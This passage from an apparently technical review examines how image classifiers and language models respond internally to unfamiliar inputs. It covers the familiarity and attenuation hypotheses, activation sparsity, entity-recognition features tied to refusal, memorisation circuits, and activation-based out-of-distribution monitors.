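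A separate result covers a network with one bias added at the output. This bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples that the network classifies by the smallest margin. The bias matches the best constant only if those examples have the same balance of classes as the whole training set.

### When unfamiliar inputs produce strong responses

Kang and colleagues found two exceptions. When they altered MNIST digits slightly to make the network misclassify them, the activations were larger than usual in every layer and the predictions moved away from the constant. They suggest that such alterations align the activations more closely with the weights. The other exception was a network that estimates age from faces. Blurring the faces reduced its activations, but adding impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, increased them and raised the estimated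 age. The network may have learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore produce a strong response if it closely matches what the weights detect.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) contrasts the drift towards a constant with networks whose outputs grow without limit. Outputs can grow this way because a ReLU network follows one linear formula within each activation region, and some regions extend forever. In the tiny network, multiplying the input (2, 1) by ten raises the output from 4 to 49. The paper notes that softmax probabilities cannot diverge like this and that normalisation layers limit the activations. However, softmax does not prevent overconfidence, because a growing gap between two class scores still pushes one probability towards 1. According to the paper, a plausible constant is also more dangerous in some respects than a wildly wrong number,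 because people are less likely to suspect it.

Whether the drift is useful depends on what the network predicts. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict rewards for ten classes: 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Averaged over the training data, choosing any given class earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best constant prediction favours declining. As the images became noisier, the network declined more often. An ordinary classifier almost never declined under the same rewards, because its best constant prediction contains only class frequencies.

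### Missing familiar features

An image classifier's highest class score tends to be lower for images from classes that were not in its training data. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that this happens mainly because familiar features are missing, rather than because the network detects new ones. By features they mean what the neurons in the penultimate layer respond to.

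In one experiment, a network was trained on six CIFAR-10 classes and tested on all ten. For images from the six known classes, about ten neurons in the penultimate layer had activations above 1, compared with about six for images from the other four classes. The lower count is consistent with a weaker response to unfamiliar images, but it doesn't show whether those six neurons are among the ten that are usually active for known classes.

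In a second experiment, Dietterich and Guyer examined which neurons lower the class score. The network had learned eight kinds of object, including dogs and bicycles, and they tested it on seven others, including cats and buses. To find neurons that respond to the object rather than the background, they strongly blurred the object in photographs of known classes and recorded which activations changed. Then, for the new-class photograph whose highest class score was the lowest, they compared each neuron's contribution (its activation times its weight) with its average contribution for photographs of known classes.

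| Neuron's usual response to the object | Weight for the predicted class | Amount by which the score fell |
|---|---|---|
| More active when the object is visible | Positive | 6.23 |
| Less active when the object is visible | Negative | 1.11 |
| More active when the object is visible | Negative | 0.13 |
| Less active when the object is visible | Positive | 0.05 |

Neurons that normally respond to the known object and support the class account for 83% of this drop. Another 15% comes from neurons that the object normally suppresses. On balance, these neurons were more active than usual, so a missing feature can also activate neurons.

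This photograph is an extreme case, but the same group of supporting neurons explained almost all the variation in the top score across the 857 new-class photographs. At the other end of the range, some new objects activated these neurons more strongly than known objects do on average. The top score separated known from new classes with an AUROC of only 0.67, so many new objects must have scored much like known ones. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which networks tend to confuse new categories with similar known ones with high confidence. Dietterich and Guyer also expect a new object to go unnoticed if a familiar one appears beside it.

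They tested three predictions of the hypothesis:

- **Hiding a known object should make it look new.** When they blurred the known objects, the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54.
- **Training on more classes should help.** Adding 80 classes to a network that had learned ten raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89. This is weak support, because richer features would probably help under other hypotheses too.
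- **The top class score should detect new classes better than Mahalanobis distance**, which uses all neurons whether or not they matter to the predicted class. On six CIFAR-10 classes, the AUROCs were 0.88 and 0.60.

The last result does not carry over to many newer networks. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared detectors on 44 ImageNet classifiers, setting each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the top class score accepted 49% of unfamiliar images, while Mahalanobis distance accepted 42.5%. In these networks, the full activation vector evidently contains information about unfamiliarity that the top class score loses.

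### Activity that the class score hides

In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose the attenuation hypothesis to explain this loss. As a classifier learns to tell known classes apart, it gives each class small weights for many neurons that matter only to other classes. Unexpected activity in those neurons then barely affects the class's score. Suppose the score for "dog" has weights (1, 1, 0) on three neurons. The average dog image, with activations (4, 3, 0), and an unfamiliar image, with activations (4, 3, 4), both score 7, although the third neuron is highly active only for the unfamiliar image.

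Rabinowitz and colleagues' main example is a class in Hiera-H, a transformer trained on ImageNet. Forty photographs of the class had an average score of 8.96, and 40 unfamiliar photographs that the network assigned to it averaged 8.14. The two groups' activations looked quite different before multiplication by the class weights, but much less so afterwards. The researchers chose unfamiliar photographs with especially confident predictions, which partly explains the similar scores. The example shows that multiplying by the class weights can hide new activity, but not how often this happens.

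They also compared each image with the average for its class, using the weighted activations either alone or together with the unweighted ones. Their score, from 0 to 1, is higher when a method both classifies known images correctly and rejects unfamiliar ones. On one set of unfamiliar images, adding the unweighted activations raised the score from 0.365 to 0.690 in ResNet-50, but only from 0.807 to 0.809 in Hiera-H. Some of the gain in ResNet-50 may come from better classification of known images, because these versions of the method also used the comparison to choose the class.

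The attenuation hypothesis adds to the familiarity hypothesis more than it contradicts it. Dietterich and Guyer's experiment splits the class score into contributions from individual neurons, and a neuron with a weight of zero contributes nothing, however active it is. The experiment can therefore show that missing features lower the score, but it cannot rule out signs of something new elsewhere in the layer's activity. Rabinowitz and colleagues looked for such signs in the layer and found them.

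Both hypotheses concern features that the network has learned. If a bicycle has a feature that no neuron responds to, neither the class scores nor the activations will reveal it. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, therefore look for new features in the image itself. They use a type of network whose calculation for one image reduces to a single set of weights, and measure how poorly those weights match the image. Adding this measure to a familiarity score reduced missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult tests, which suggests that some new features have little effect on the activations.

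### Average activation profiles in two networks

Ponde and colleagues asked whether unfamiliar categories produce activations as consistent as familiar ones do. They studied the penultimate layers of two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and the smaller MobileNetV2. They used the average activations of 100 photographs, expressed as shares, as each category's profile and measured each image's Kullback–Leibler divergence from that profile.

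In both networks, images of cats, dogs and cars were closest to the profile of their own category. The cat and dog profiles were the most similar, and the cat and car profiles were the least. Cats and dogs were also closer to each other than either was to cars when measured by cosine and Mahalanobis distances.

Rangoli is a South Asian art form that uses geometric and floral patterns. Neither rangoli nor microscopy is an ImageNet class, and images in both categories diverged much more from their own category's profile than images of cats, dogs or cars did. The networks' labels for them also varied more. The most common label covered 22% of rangoli images in ResNet-50 and 14% in MobileNetV2, and 15% and 12% of microscopy images, respectively. The five most common labels covered 37–63% of the images in these two categories, compared with 89–99% for cats, dogs and cars. This difference is probably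 exaggerated, because Ponde and colleagues merged the labels for individual breeds and types of car into broader groups.

Photographs of Turkish roads diverged more from a profile of Indian roads than other photographs of Indian roads did. Ponde and colleagues point to differences in vegetation, vehicles, road markings and surroundings.

Images of sleeping cats and standing cats had almost the same range of divergences from a profile of sleeping cats, so pose made little difference by this measure.

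They made a similar comparison in the language models GPT-OSS-20B and BERT-large. Sentences about computer science were clearly separate from lines by Shakespeare, and sentences about two branches of computer science were also separate from each other. Hateful tweets about an election were almost inseparable from other tweets about it, even after the researchers added an instruction to classify them.

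The rangoli result could mean that the network has no stable way of processing the category, or that the photographs vary more. Suppose half the images in a category divide their activity between two neurons as 90% and 10%, and the other half as 10% and 90%. The profile is then 50% and 50%, and every image has a divergence of 0.37 from it, even if both kinds of image are familiar. A fair comparison would need familiar categories as visually varied as rangoli, or unfamiliar ones as uniform as cats.

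The road result has a similar weakness because the Indian and Turkish photographs came from separate collections on Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets. The difference may therefore reflect cameras or framing as well as the roads. Comparing Indian roads from two collections would show how much the collection matters. The sleeping and standing cats came from one collection, which may partly explain why they differed so little. Ponde and colleagues used about 100 images per category and two networks, and they call their findings "indicative rather than conclusive".

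Even without these problems, the experiment could not show whether unfamiliar images produce a weaker response or a different one. Kullback–Leibler divergence ignores overall strength, so it would miss a uniformly weaker response. But the response (0, 3, 0) in the earlier table, in which one usual neuron is silent and nothing new is active, has a divergence of 0.85 from the average dog. The familiarity hypothesis would therefore predict high divergence if some familiar features are missing and others remain. Because the profiles cover only one layer, they also cannot show where in the network the response to an unfamiliar image begins to differ.

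### Weaker, different or both?

An unfamiliar image can activate a classifier's neurons more weakly than a familiar one does, or it can activate neurons associated with the wrong class. *Deephys* (Sarkar, Groth and colleagues, 2023) compared an 18-layer ResNet's responses to ImageNet photographs and to sketches. In photographs, one neuron in the penultimate layer responded to animals in water, another to old buildings and a third to hourglass shapes. In sketches they responded to much the same things, but their peak activations were 61%, 87% and 82% of those for photographs. A sketch of brain coral, however, most strongly activated neurons that normally respond to wool, and the network labelled it "wool".

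Averages over many images also suggest that some networks respond more weakly to unfamiliar images. *DAVIS* (2026) reports that most channels have a lower mean, spread and maximum for these images. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that familiar and unfamiliar images produce similarly shaped distributions of penultimate-layer activations in a vision transformer, differing mainly in spread. In ResNet-50, the shapes differed, which a uniform weakening could not explain. These distributions pool all the neurons, so they don't show which ones respond.

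Unfamiliar images do not always produce shorter activation vectors. Müller and Hein conclude that earlier reports of shorter vectors do not hold across modern networks, and Rabinowitz and colleagues note that unfamiliar images produce longer vectors in some networks and shorter ones in others. Length also varies between familiar classes, so a short vector may come from a familiar image whose class usually produces short vectors.

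The evidence that unfamiliar images change the direction of activation vectors is stronger. When Müller and Hein divided every activation vector by its length before calculating Mahalanobis distance, the share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar fell from 42.5% to 34.9% on average, and the method improved in 41 of the 44 networks. Part of the improvement came from a better description of the familiar classes, whose vectors vary too much in length for the original method. But because the detector now had only direction to work with, unfamiliar images must also differ in direction, including some that activate a network very weakly. In one transformer, the original method failed on 10 of 17 types of simple artificial image, such as plain black ones, because their short vectors looked ordinary, while the new method failed on none.

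The evidence therefore suggests that unfamiliar inputs change the balance of activity among neurons and often, but not always, weaken the response. It does not support a separate route for such inputs. They activate neurons that the network developed for its training classes, and an image that happens to excite the right combination can produce a full-strength response and be mistaken for a familiar one.

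## How language models respond to unfamiliar and difficult inputs

Unfamiliar inputs are harder to identify for a language model than for an image classifier, because the language model's training text touches on almost every subject and outsiders usually cannot inspect it. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as difficult questions, questions about people who don't exist, or symbols kept out of the training data of a small model they train themselves. These substitutes do not all test the same thing; a difficult question, for example, may be familiar to the model.

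### Harder questions and more concentrated hidden states

Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, examined the final token's hidden state after the last layer. They measured how much of this vector is concentrated in a few entries, using a quantity called Top-k Energy:

Top-k Energy = (sum of hᵢ² over the largest k% of entries) / (sum of hᵢ² over all entries)

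Here the hᵢ are the entries of the hidden state, and "largest" means largest in absolute value. Suppose a hidden state has the ten entries (3, −2, 2, 1, −1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The largest 10% is a single entry, the 3, so the Top-10% Energy is 9/20, or 45%. For (4, 1, −1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), it is 16/20, or 80%. The second vector is more concentrated, or sparser, although both have the same length, √20. Doubling or halving every entry does not change a vector's Top-k Energy.

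The experiments covered four kinds of difficulty:

- **Reasoning complexity.** MATH-500 contains 500 problems in five levels, from basic arithmetic to competition mathematics. DeepMath-103K is a larger collection with finer difficulty scores.
- **Number of answer choices.** Multiple-choice questions from 14 academic subjects came with 10, 15 or 20 options.
- **Conflicting knowledge.** Some prompts contradicted common knowledge, for instance by stating that an equation shows the equality of nine expressions.
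- **Context length.** The same questions followed background texts of about 8,000 to 64,000 tokens.

The models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families and had between 1 billion and about 70 billion parameters. They had to answer directly, because the pattern was less stable when they wrote out their reasoning first. For all four kinds of difficulty, harder inputs produced sparser hidden states on average. In Qwen2.5-7B, three measures of sparsity each correlated with the MATH-500 difficulty level at more than 0.89 in absolute value. In Qwen2.5-3B, conflicting knowledge raised Top-5% Energy by about six percentage points.

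### How far the trend reaches

The high correlations describe a trend over five levels. For single problems the relationship is much noisier, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge. On DeepMath-103K, the correlation between difficulty and Top-10% Energy was 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.27 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so difficulty accounts for about 2% and 7% of the variation. These correlations are too weak to tell reliably from one hidden state whether a problem is hard. The p-value for Qwen2.5-7B was below 10⁻¹¹⁷, but this does not indicate a strong relationship, because with 10,000 problems a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce such a value.

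The trend also appears mainly at the end of the network. In layer 8 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation with Top-10% Energy was −0.09, the opposite of the pattern in the last layer. Longer background texts barely changed the intermediate layers. Since the model turns the last hidden state directly into scores for the next token, the change may have more to do with the model's next word than with the computation that led to it.

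Difficulty is also an imperfect proxy for unfamiliarity. A competition problem may resemble thousands of others in the training data, and extra answer choices make a prompt longer as well as harder. A more direct test put different contexts before simple questions, such as one about the colour of mangoes. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Top-5% Energy averaged 57% after a true, related sentence, 60% after a false one and 76% after a random word such as "Promotion". Prompt length alone can't explain both this result and the one for background texts, because the sparsest hidden states followed the shortest context in this test and the longest in the background-text test. But a stray word before a question is unusual in both form and content, and this test doesn't separate their effects.

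Top-k Energy can also rise either because most entries have weakened or because the response has shifted to other entries, and the measure doesn't distinguish the two. Halving every entry of the first example except the 3 raises its Top-10% Energy from 45% to 77%, almost as much as moving to the second example does. Jin and colleagues also report that the average absolute entry is smaller for harder inputs, but this doesn't show which change occurred. The average falls from 1 to 0.8 between the two example vectors even though their length is the same. Because the entries of a hidden state are not neurons, a sparser hidden state does not mean that fewer neurons are active.

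Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, measured the length of hidden states. In several Qwen3 models given the same questions, hidden states were longer when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered at once, and the gap grew in later layers. This experiment did not compare hard questions with easy ones. Across four models, length in the last quarter of the layers correlated with uncertainty about the next token (0.52 to 0.67). Uncertain language models therefore may not behave like image classifiers, whose activations often shrink for unfamiliar images.

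### A two-phase account of learning

To find out where the pattern comes from, Jin and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on an artificial knowledge graph. Each fact was a short string such as "Q1 P5 Q2", meaning that relation 5 links entity 1 to entity 2. Rules connected the relations. For example, if one relation links x to y and another links y to z, a third may link x to z. They tested the models on training facts and on two sets of unseen facts, one derived from rules of at least three steps and the other from rules of one or two steps. The set with shorter rules was harder because those rules often allowed several valid answers.

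In the largest model, with 1.34 billion parameters, Top-5% Energy increased with difficulty:

| Training steps | Facts from training | Unseen facts, long rules | Unseen facts, short rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 30.28% | 30.54% | 30.84% |
| 2,000 | 30.00% | 30.23% | 30.55% |
| 2,500 | 29.60% | 29.75% | 30.11% |

After 2,500 steps, accuracy on the three sets was 81%, 63% and 38%. Smaller models showed no clear trend, so Jin and colleagues conclude that the pattern comes from learning rather than from the transformer design. But the differences in the pattern are only about half a percentage point. Both sets of unseen facts are also new to the model, so the hardest set's higher values may come from the ambiguity of its questions.

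In a longer training run, Top-5% Energy for a fixed set of training examples rose from 27.5% to a peak of about 32% around step 1,300, while accuracy climbed from near 10% to above 60%. Top-5% Energy then fell to about 28% by step 5,000, while accuracy held steady at around 75%. Jin and colleagues interpret the rise as a phase in which the model selects useful features, and the fall as one in which it spreads the information over more of the hidden state. They propose that this second phase remains incomplete for unfamiliar inputs, whose representations therefore stay sparser.

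The table gives this proposal little support. If the second phase favoured familiar inputs, the gap between the first and last columns should widen, but it narrowed slightly between steps 1,500 and 2,500, from 0.56 to 0.51 percentage points. This happened because hidden states for the hardest facts spread out as quickly as those for memorised ones. These checkpoints cover only part of the second phase, so the gap could widen later.

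Jin and colleagues also prove that a simplified model can go through two such phases. In the proof, the first phase comes from weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training. But the transformers in the experiment were trained without weight decay, so the proof doesn't explain the rise seen there.

### Recognising a name

A question can be easy to understand even when the model has learned nothing about the person it concerns. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku handles such questions. The method, which the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* explains, trains a substitute for the model's MLPs whose units, called features, are easier to interpret than neurons. The researchers can then estimate how the active features influence one another and the next token.

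They describe the following mechanism:

1. By default, a user's question activates features that promote declining to answer.
2. A name the model recognises, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features.
3. These suppress the features for declining, and the model answers.
4. An unrecognised name, such as Michael Batkin, leaves the default in place, and the model declines.

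The mechanism can misfire when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact in question. For example, the name of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, may be familiar enough to stop the model from declining to answer, and it then invents an answer. Lindsey and colleagues also caused such an error deliberately. When they switched on features for a known answer in the question about Michael Batkin, the model replied that he plays chess.

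In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found a related mechanism in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it and as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and compared how often known and unknown names activated each direction.

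The directions that best separated the two groups lay in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. One was active for "Yellow Submarine" and another for the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". To test their effect, Ferrando and colleagues added a direction d to the hidden state h at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's question:

new hidden state = h + αd

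Here α sets how strongly the direction is added. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the "unknown" direction made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse to answer almost every time. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a signal for unknown names promotes refusal than that recognition suppresses it.

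The pushes were about twice as long as the hidden state, far outside the model's normal range. The researchers also tried an intervention without this problem. They altered the weights so that no component could write the "unknown" direction into the hidden state, and refusals fell sharply. They found similar but weaker effects in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The "unknown" direction also interferes with retrieving facts. Normally, attention heads in later layers copy information from the last token of a name to the end of the prompt. The direction reduces these heads' attention to the name. The tracing method that Lindsey and colleagues used would not reveal this effect, because it doesn't explain why a model attends to particular tokens. An unfamiliar name thus seems to weaken part of the usual retrieval process as well as promote a different response.

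A later attempt to reproduce part of the mechanism had mixed results. An undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, describes tests on the base version of Gemma 2 2B. This version was not trained as an assistant and does not decline to answer by default, so the tests could not cover that half of the mechanism. After "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model gave "basketball" a probability of 72.8%. For Michael Batkin, the most likely completion was "golf" at 12.1%, and "basketball" had 3.4%.

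Basketball became the top answer for Batkin, at 12.5%, when the 4,697 features that only Jordan's prompt had activated were added at twice their normal strength. But some of these features presumably represent basketball, so the intervention may have transferred the answer rather than a signal of recognition. A test in Arabic also suggests this. The model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and adding the Eiffel Tower's features to a prompt about an invented tower made Dubai more likely for that tower too.

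Removing features gave no evidence that a small set of them signals recognition. Removing the 4,697 features lowered the probability of "basketball" for Jordan by about 30 percentage points, but removing the same number of random features had a similar effect. Another 106 features were active for three known names and for none of the unknown ones, yet removing them had less effect than removing 535 random features. In all five pairs of prompts, the unknown name activated more features than the known one, for example 7,035 for Batkin and 5,804 for Jordan. One would expect the opposite if unfamiliar names simply produced a weaker response, though rare names may also break into more tokens, which would add features.

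### Recalled and computed answers

A model could answer a question from its training data by recalling a stored answer, without doing the calculation that a new question requires. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reason to Rote* by giving small transformers wrong answers to memorise. One model learned four-digit addition from 40,000 sums, 5% of which had random results, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. Another learned to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" from data that also included some wrong answers. By the end of training, the models reproduced the wrong answers almost perfectly and also solved new questions.

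The addition model learned to add before it memorised the exceptions. Early in training, it gave the correct result, 5485 in the example, although its training data contained only the wrong one. After it switched to the wrong answers, it still computed the correct ones. Du and colleagues showed this by applying the model's final conversion into token scores to the hidden states of earlier layers. In the second-to-last layer, the correct first digit had the highest score for about half of these sums, and the memorised digit for about 10%. In the last layer, the memorised digit had the highest score for about 100% of them.

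This shows that the correct result is present, but not that recall depends on the calculation. To test whether it does, Du and colleagues used the questions about people. To work out the answer for Adam, the model must first identify his mentor, Drew, and then find Drew's crush. A memorised answer doesn't require identifying Drew. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the mentor's identity from the hidden state, then removed the directions that these classifiers relied on. This harmed memorised answers too, though less than computed ones.

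They also searched for the circuits behind each kind of answer by estimating how much each connection between the model's components contributes to the output. The circuits for computed answers appeared to lie inside the larger circuits for memorised ones. In the addition model, neurons in the higher layers had shifted their responses slightly to fit the wrong results. So memorising an exception added to the existing calculation rather than bypassing it.

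The order of learning may have influenced this outcome, because a model that can already add has a calculation to build exceptions on. In some other experiments, networks memorise first and learn the rule much later, and Du and colleagues don't claim that their finding applies there. Memorised text also can't always build on a rule, because no calculation produces the next sentence of a particular article.

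Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, studied this second kind of recall in GPT-Neo-125m, a small language model. They collected 4,047 Wikipedia passages for which the model, given the first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. They shortened each opening until the model no longer reproduced the passage, to find where recall begins to fail. They then looked separately for the connections that start recall and those that continue it after the first memorised token.

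Each circuit contained at most 5% of the model's connections. A circuit that starts recall could also continue it, but a circuit that only continues recall could not start it, so starting recall seems to need something that continuing it does not. Circuits that prevent recall also worked on computer code, emails and web pages, while those that trigger it were more specific to one kind of text.

The search swaps activations between two prompts, one that leads to recall and one that doesn't, and looks for connections that account for the difference in output. Connections outside the circuit still operate, with values from the other prompt, so any processing that both prompts share can be essential to recall without appearing in the circuit. The result therefore does not establish that recall takes a separate route through 5% of the network.

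### Familiar and unseen symbols

The wrong sums were exceptions to a rule the model had learned. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, report the converse experiment, in which the same rule applied to familiar symbols and to symbols absent from training. An AI system called Qiushi Engine carried out the research. In each task, the model received four pairs of symbols and had to find one symbol's partner. With words in place of symbols, the pairs might be "A is red, B is blue, C is green, D is yellow", and the answer for B would be "blue".

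After initial training, the models answered all questions about familiar symbols correctly and 87.5% of those about unseen symbols, where guessing would give 25%. Further training to predict the entire sequence reduced these figures to 87.2% and 40.2%, so a model can still do well on familiar symbols after losing much of its accuracy on unseen ones. Training that alternated between whole sequences and answers alone resulted in 100% and 83.3%.

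The system then looked for the signal that selects the answer. In the first layer, it took the difference between the average hidden state at the correct answer's position and the average at the other three positions as a selection direction. It then either removed this direction from the hidden states or moved its values from one answer's position to another's. The table shows the effect for unseen symbols.

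| Further training | Correct, no intervention | Correct, signal removed | Answer follows the moved signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 25.0% | 67.6% |
| Whole sequences | 40.2% | 31.1% | 31.4% |
| Fixed mixture of sequences and answers | 75.5% | 33.6% | 48.2% |
| Alternating sequences and answers | 83.3% | 38.7% | 63.9% |

Before further training, removing the signal reduced accuracy to chance, and moving it usually changed the answer to match, so the models depended on it to answer questions about symbols they had never seen. Training on whole sequences first weakened the signal. The models then began using it again for familiar symbols, but less so for unseen ones. They could still use it for familiar symbols when the other pairs contained unfamiliar ones, so the difficulty came from the queried symbol rather than the unfamiliar context.

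To check whether the signal had moved to a different direction for unseen symbols, the system fitted new directions to questions about those symbols and repeated the intervention. After training on whole sequences, moving the signal still had less effect than after alternating training. This makes a simple change of direction an unlikely explanation, but a more complicated change is still possible. The experiment used only two training runs, both chosen because the models had initially learned to handle unseen symbols, so it doesn't show how often such models learn this.

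### Where a separate route begins

The experiments on wrong answers and on unseen symbols both show that a calculation can serve familiar and new inputs. In the addition model, memorised inputs go through the calculation, but later layers replace the result. After training on whole sequences, by contrast, unseen symbols often do not trigger a calculation that still works for familiar ones. The 40.2% accuracy on unseen symbols is not evidence that another method takes over.

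The findings on verbatim recall are compatible with this picture, but they also show that some connections matter for starting a memorised passage and not for continuing it. This is evidence of specialised parts within a shared network. Lasy and colleagues looked only for differences, so their findings do not show whether the model would have used the remaining parts to write a new sentence as well.

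Refusing to answer comes closest to being a separate process for unfamiliar inputs. Known and unknown names activate different directions, and changing those directions can make a model refuse a question it would have answered, or the reverse. But the best directions appear only in the middle layers, and the "unknown" direction also weakens the ordinary retrieval of facts. Models seem to respond distinctly to unfamiliar names only if they have been trained to. Gemma's developers included examples of refusals in its training to reduce invented answers. The base model, without that training, spread its probability over several sports when given the name Michael Batkin.

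## Flagging unfamiliar inputs by their activations

Unfamiliar images usually change the balance of activity among a classifier's neurons, so a program that records the activations might detect such an image even when the network classifies it with high confidence. These programs, called monitors or detectors, leave the trained network unchanged. They store a description of its activations on training images and flag any new input whose activations fit that description poorly. They differ mainly in what they store and how they measure the fit.

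### A set of patterns for each class

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, designed a monitor for safety-critical uses such as automated driving. It watches one ReLU layer near the output and works as follows:

1. After training, run the training images through the network again and record the on/off pattern of each image that the network classifies correctly.
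2. Keep a separate set of patterns for each class.
3. Add to each set all patterns within a chosen Hamming distance of a recorded one.
4. For a new input, look up its pattern in the set for the predicted class, and raise a warning if it isn't there.

If the only recorded pattern is 001, a permitted distance of 1 adds 101, 011 and 000. In a layer of 40 neurons, a permitted distance of 2 adds up to 820 patterns around each recorded one. The monitor stores each set as a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that checks one neuron's state at a time, so a lookup takes at most one step per neuron, however many patterns the set contains. These diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so for wider layers Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons that most influence the class score.

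The monitor was tested on MNIST digits and German traffic signs. For the digits, it used a layer of 40 neurons. For the traffic signs, it used a quarter of the neurons in an 84-neuron layer and only the patterns for stop signs.

| Task | Permitted distance | Images flagged | Flagged images that the network misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
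| Digits | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% |
| Stop signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Stop signs | 1 | 15.00% | 19.44% |
| Stop signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Stop signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

The digit network misclassified 1.19% of all images. With a permitted distance of 2, a flagged digit was therefore about 27 times as likely to be misclassified as an average one, but the flags caught only about one in six of the network's errors. With a distance of 0, they caught about two thirds of the errors but also flagged many more images, nearly nine in ten of which the network had classified correctly. Cheng and colleagues suggest increasing the distance on a labelled validation set until flagged images are likely to be misclassified.

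The experiment shows that unusual patterns often accompany errors, but it doesn't test whether the monitor can detect unfamiliar inputs, because all these images came from the same collections as the training images. Cheng and colleagues emphasise that whenever the monitor gives a warning, no recorded pattern for the predicted class lies within the permitted distance. This guarantee applies to the pattern, not the image, and it doesn't cover inputs that pass without a warning, so an image of a bicycle can still pass if it produces a pattern that the monitor has stored for dogs.

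### A pattern for every training image

Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, considered this monitor too inefficient for modern networks. Their detector stores one pattern per training image for each of several layers, without using decision diagrams.

To obtain one bit per channel in a convolutional layer, some methods set the bit to 1 if the channel's peak or average over all positions exceeds a threshold. The threshold is a chosen percentile, so a 1 means the channel is strongly active rather than merely above zero. Such a pattern no longer determines the formula the network applies, even if it covers every layer.

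In each layer, the detector finds the smallest Hamming distance between a new image's activation pattern and any stored pattern. In one version, it flags the image if this distance exceeds a threshold in a majority of layers. In the other, it rescales the distances, subtracts the thresholds and adds up the results.

At one bit per channel, a layer with 512 channels needs 64 bytes per image, or 3.2 megabytes for 50,000 training images. Storing the activations as 32-bit numbers would take 32 times as much. The number of comparisons grows with the training set, but a graphics processor compares bits quickly. The detector took 8 milliseconds per image on VGG-16 and 15 on ResNet-50. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance took 217 and 86 milliseconds, respectively, and a method that uses only the class scores took 3 and 8.

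Olber and colleagues used a set of unfamiliar images to choose the percentile, the layers and the thresholds. A detector tuned this way might detect only images from that set, so they tested it on different unfamiliar images. They ran 308 experiments with different combinations of seven datasets for training, tuning and testing.

On VGG-16, Olber and colleagues' method had an average AUROC of 0.914, against 0.884 for Mahalanobis distance, the next best method. On ResNet-50 it averaged 0.857, against 0.856 for ODIN, which rescales the class scores and alters the image slightly. The ResNet-50 result is a tie, especially as Olber and colleagues chose the settings for this comparison by how accurate those settings were on the same benchmark, yet they call their lead considerable. The averages combine easy and hard cases. For VGG-16, the AUROC was above 0.999 when the familiar images were MNIST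 digits but 0.772 when they were the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

### A histogram for every neuron

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, compare one neuron at a time with its own history. They don't use the activation alone, but combine it with the neuron's influence on the prediction:

state = σ(α × activation × gradient)

The gradient measures how quickly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution over the classes and the network's probabilities changes with the activation. The function σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1, and α sets the steepness of that mapping.

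Suppose a network assigns two classes probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, which differ from an even split by 0.38 and −0.38. A neuron in the penultimate layer has an activation of 4 and weights of 1 and −1 for the two class scores. The neuron's state is its activation times its gradient, which is 4 × (1 × 0.38 + (−1) × (−0.38)) = 3.04. The state would be zero if both weights were zero, or if each class had a probability of 0.5. A neuron's state therefore depends on its activation, its effect on the class scores and the network's confidence.

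For each neuron, the detector stores a histogram of the states that training images produced. With 50 bins for each of the 2,048 channels in the last block of ResNet-50, this amounts to about 100,000 counts, however many training images there are. For a new input, the detector finds the bin that each neuron's state falls into and computes:

coverage = min(number of training images in the bin / N, 1)

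Here N is the number of training images a bin needs to count as fully covered. If N is 50 and the bin contains 10 training images, the coverage is 0.2. The detector averages the coverage over the neurons in each layer, adds these averages across layers and flags inputs with a low total.

Preparation is fast because 1,000 training images are enough for ResNet-50. On ImageNet it took five to eight seconds, compared with about 18 minutes for ViM, a detector that combines activations with class scores. Computing the gradients adds work for each new input. Processing the test images took 40 seconds with one block of layers and 70 seconds with three, while the competing methods took 42 to 48 seconds.

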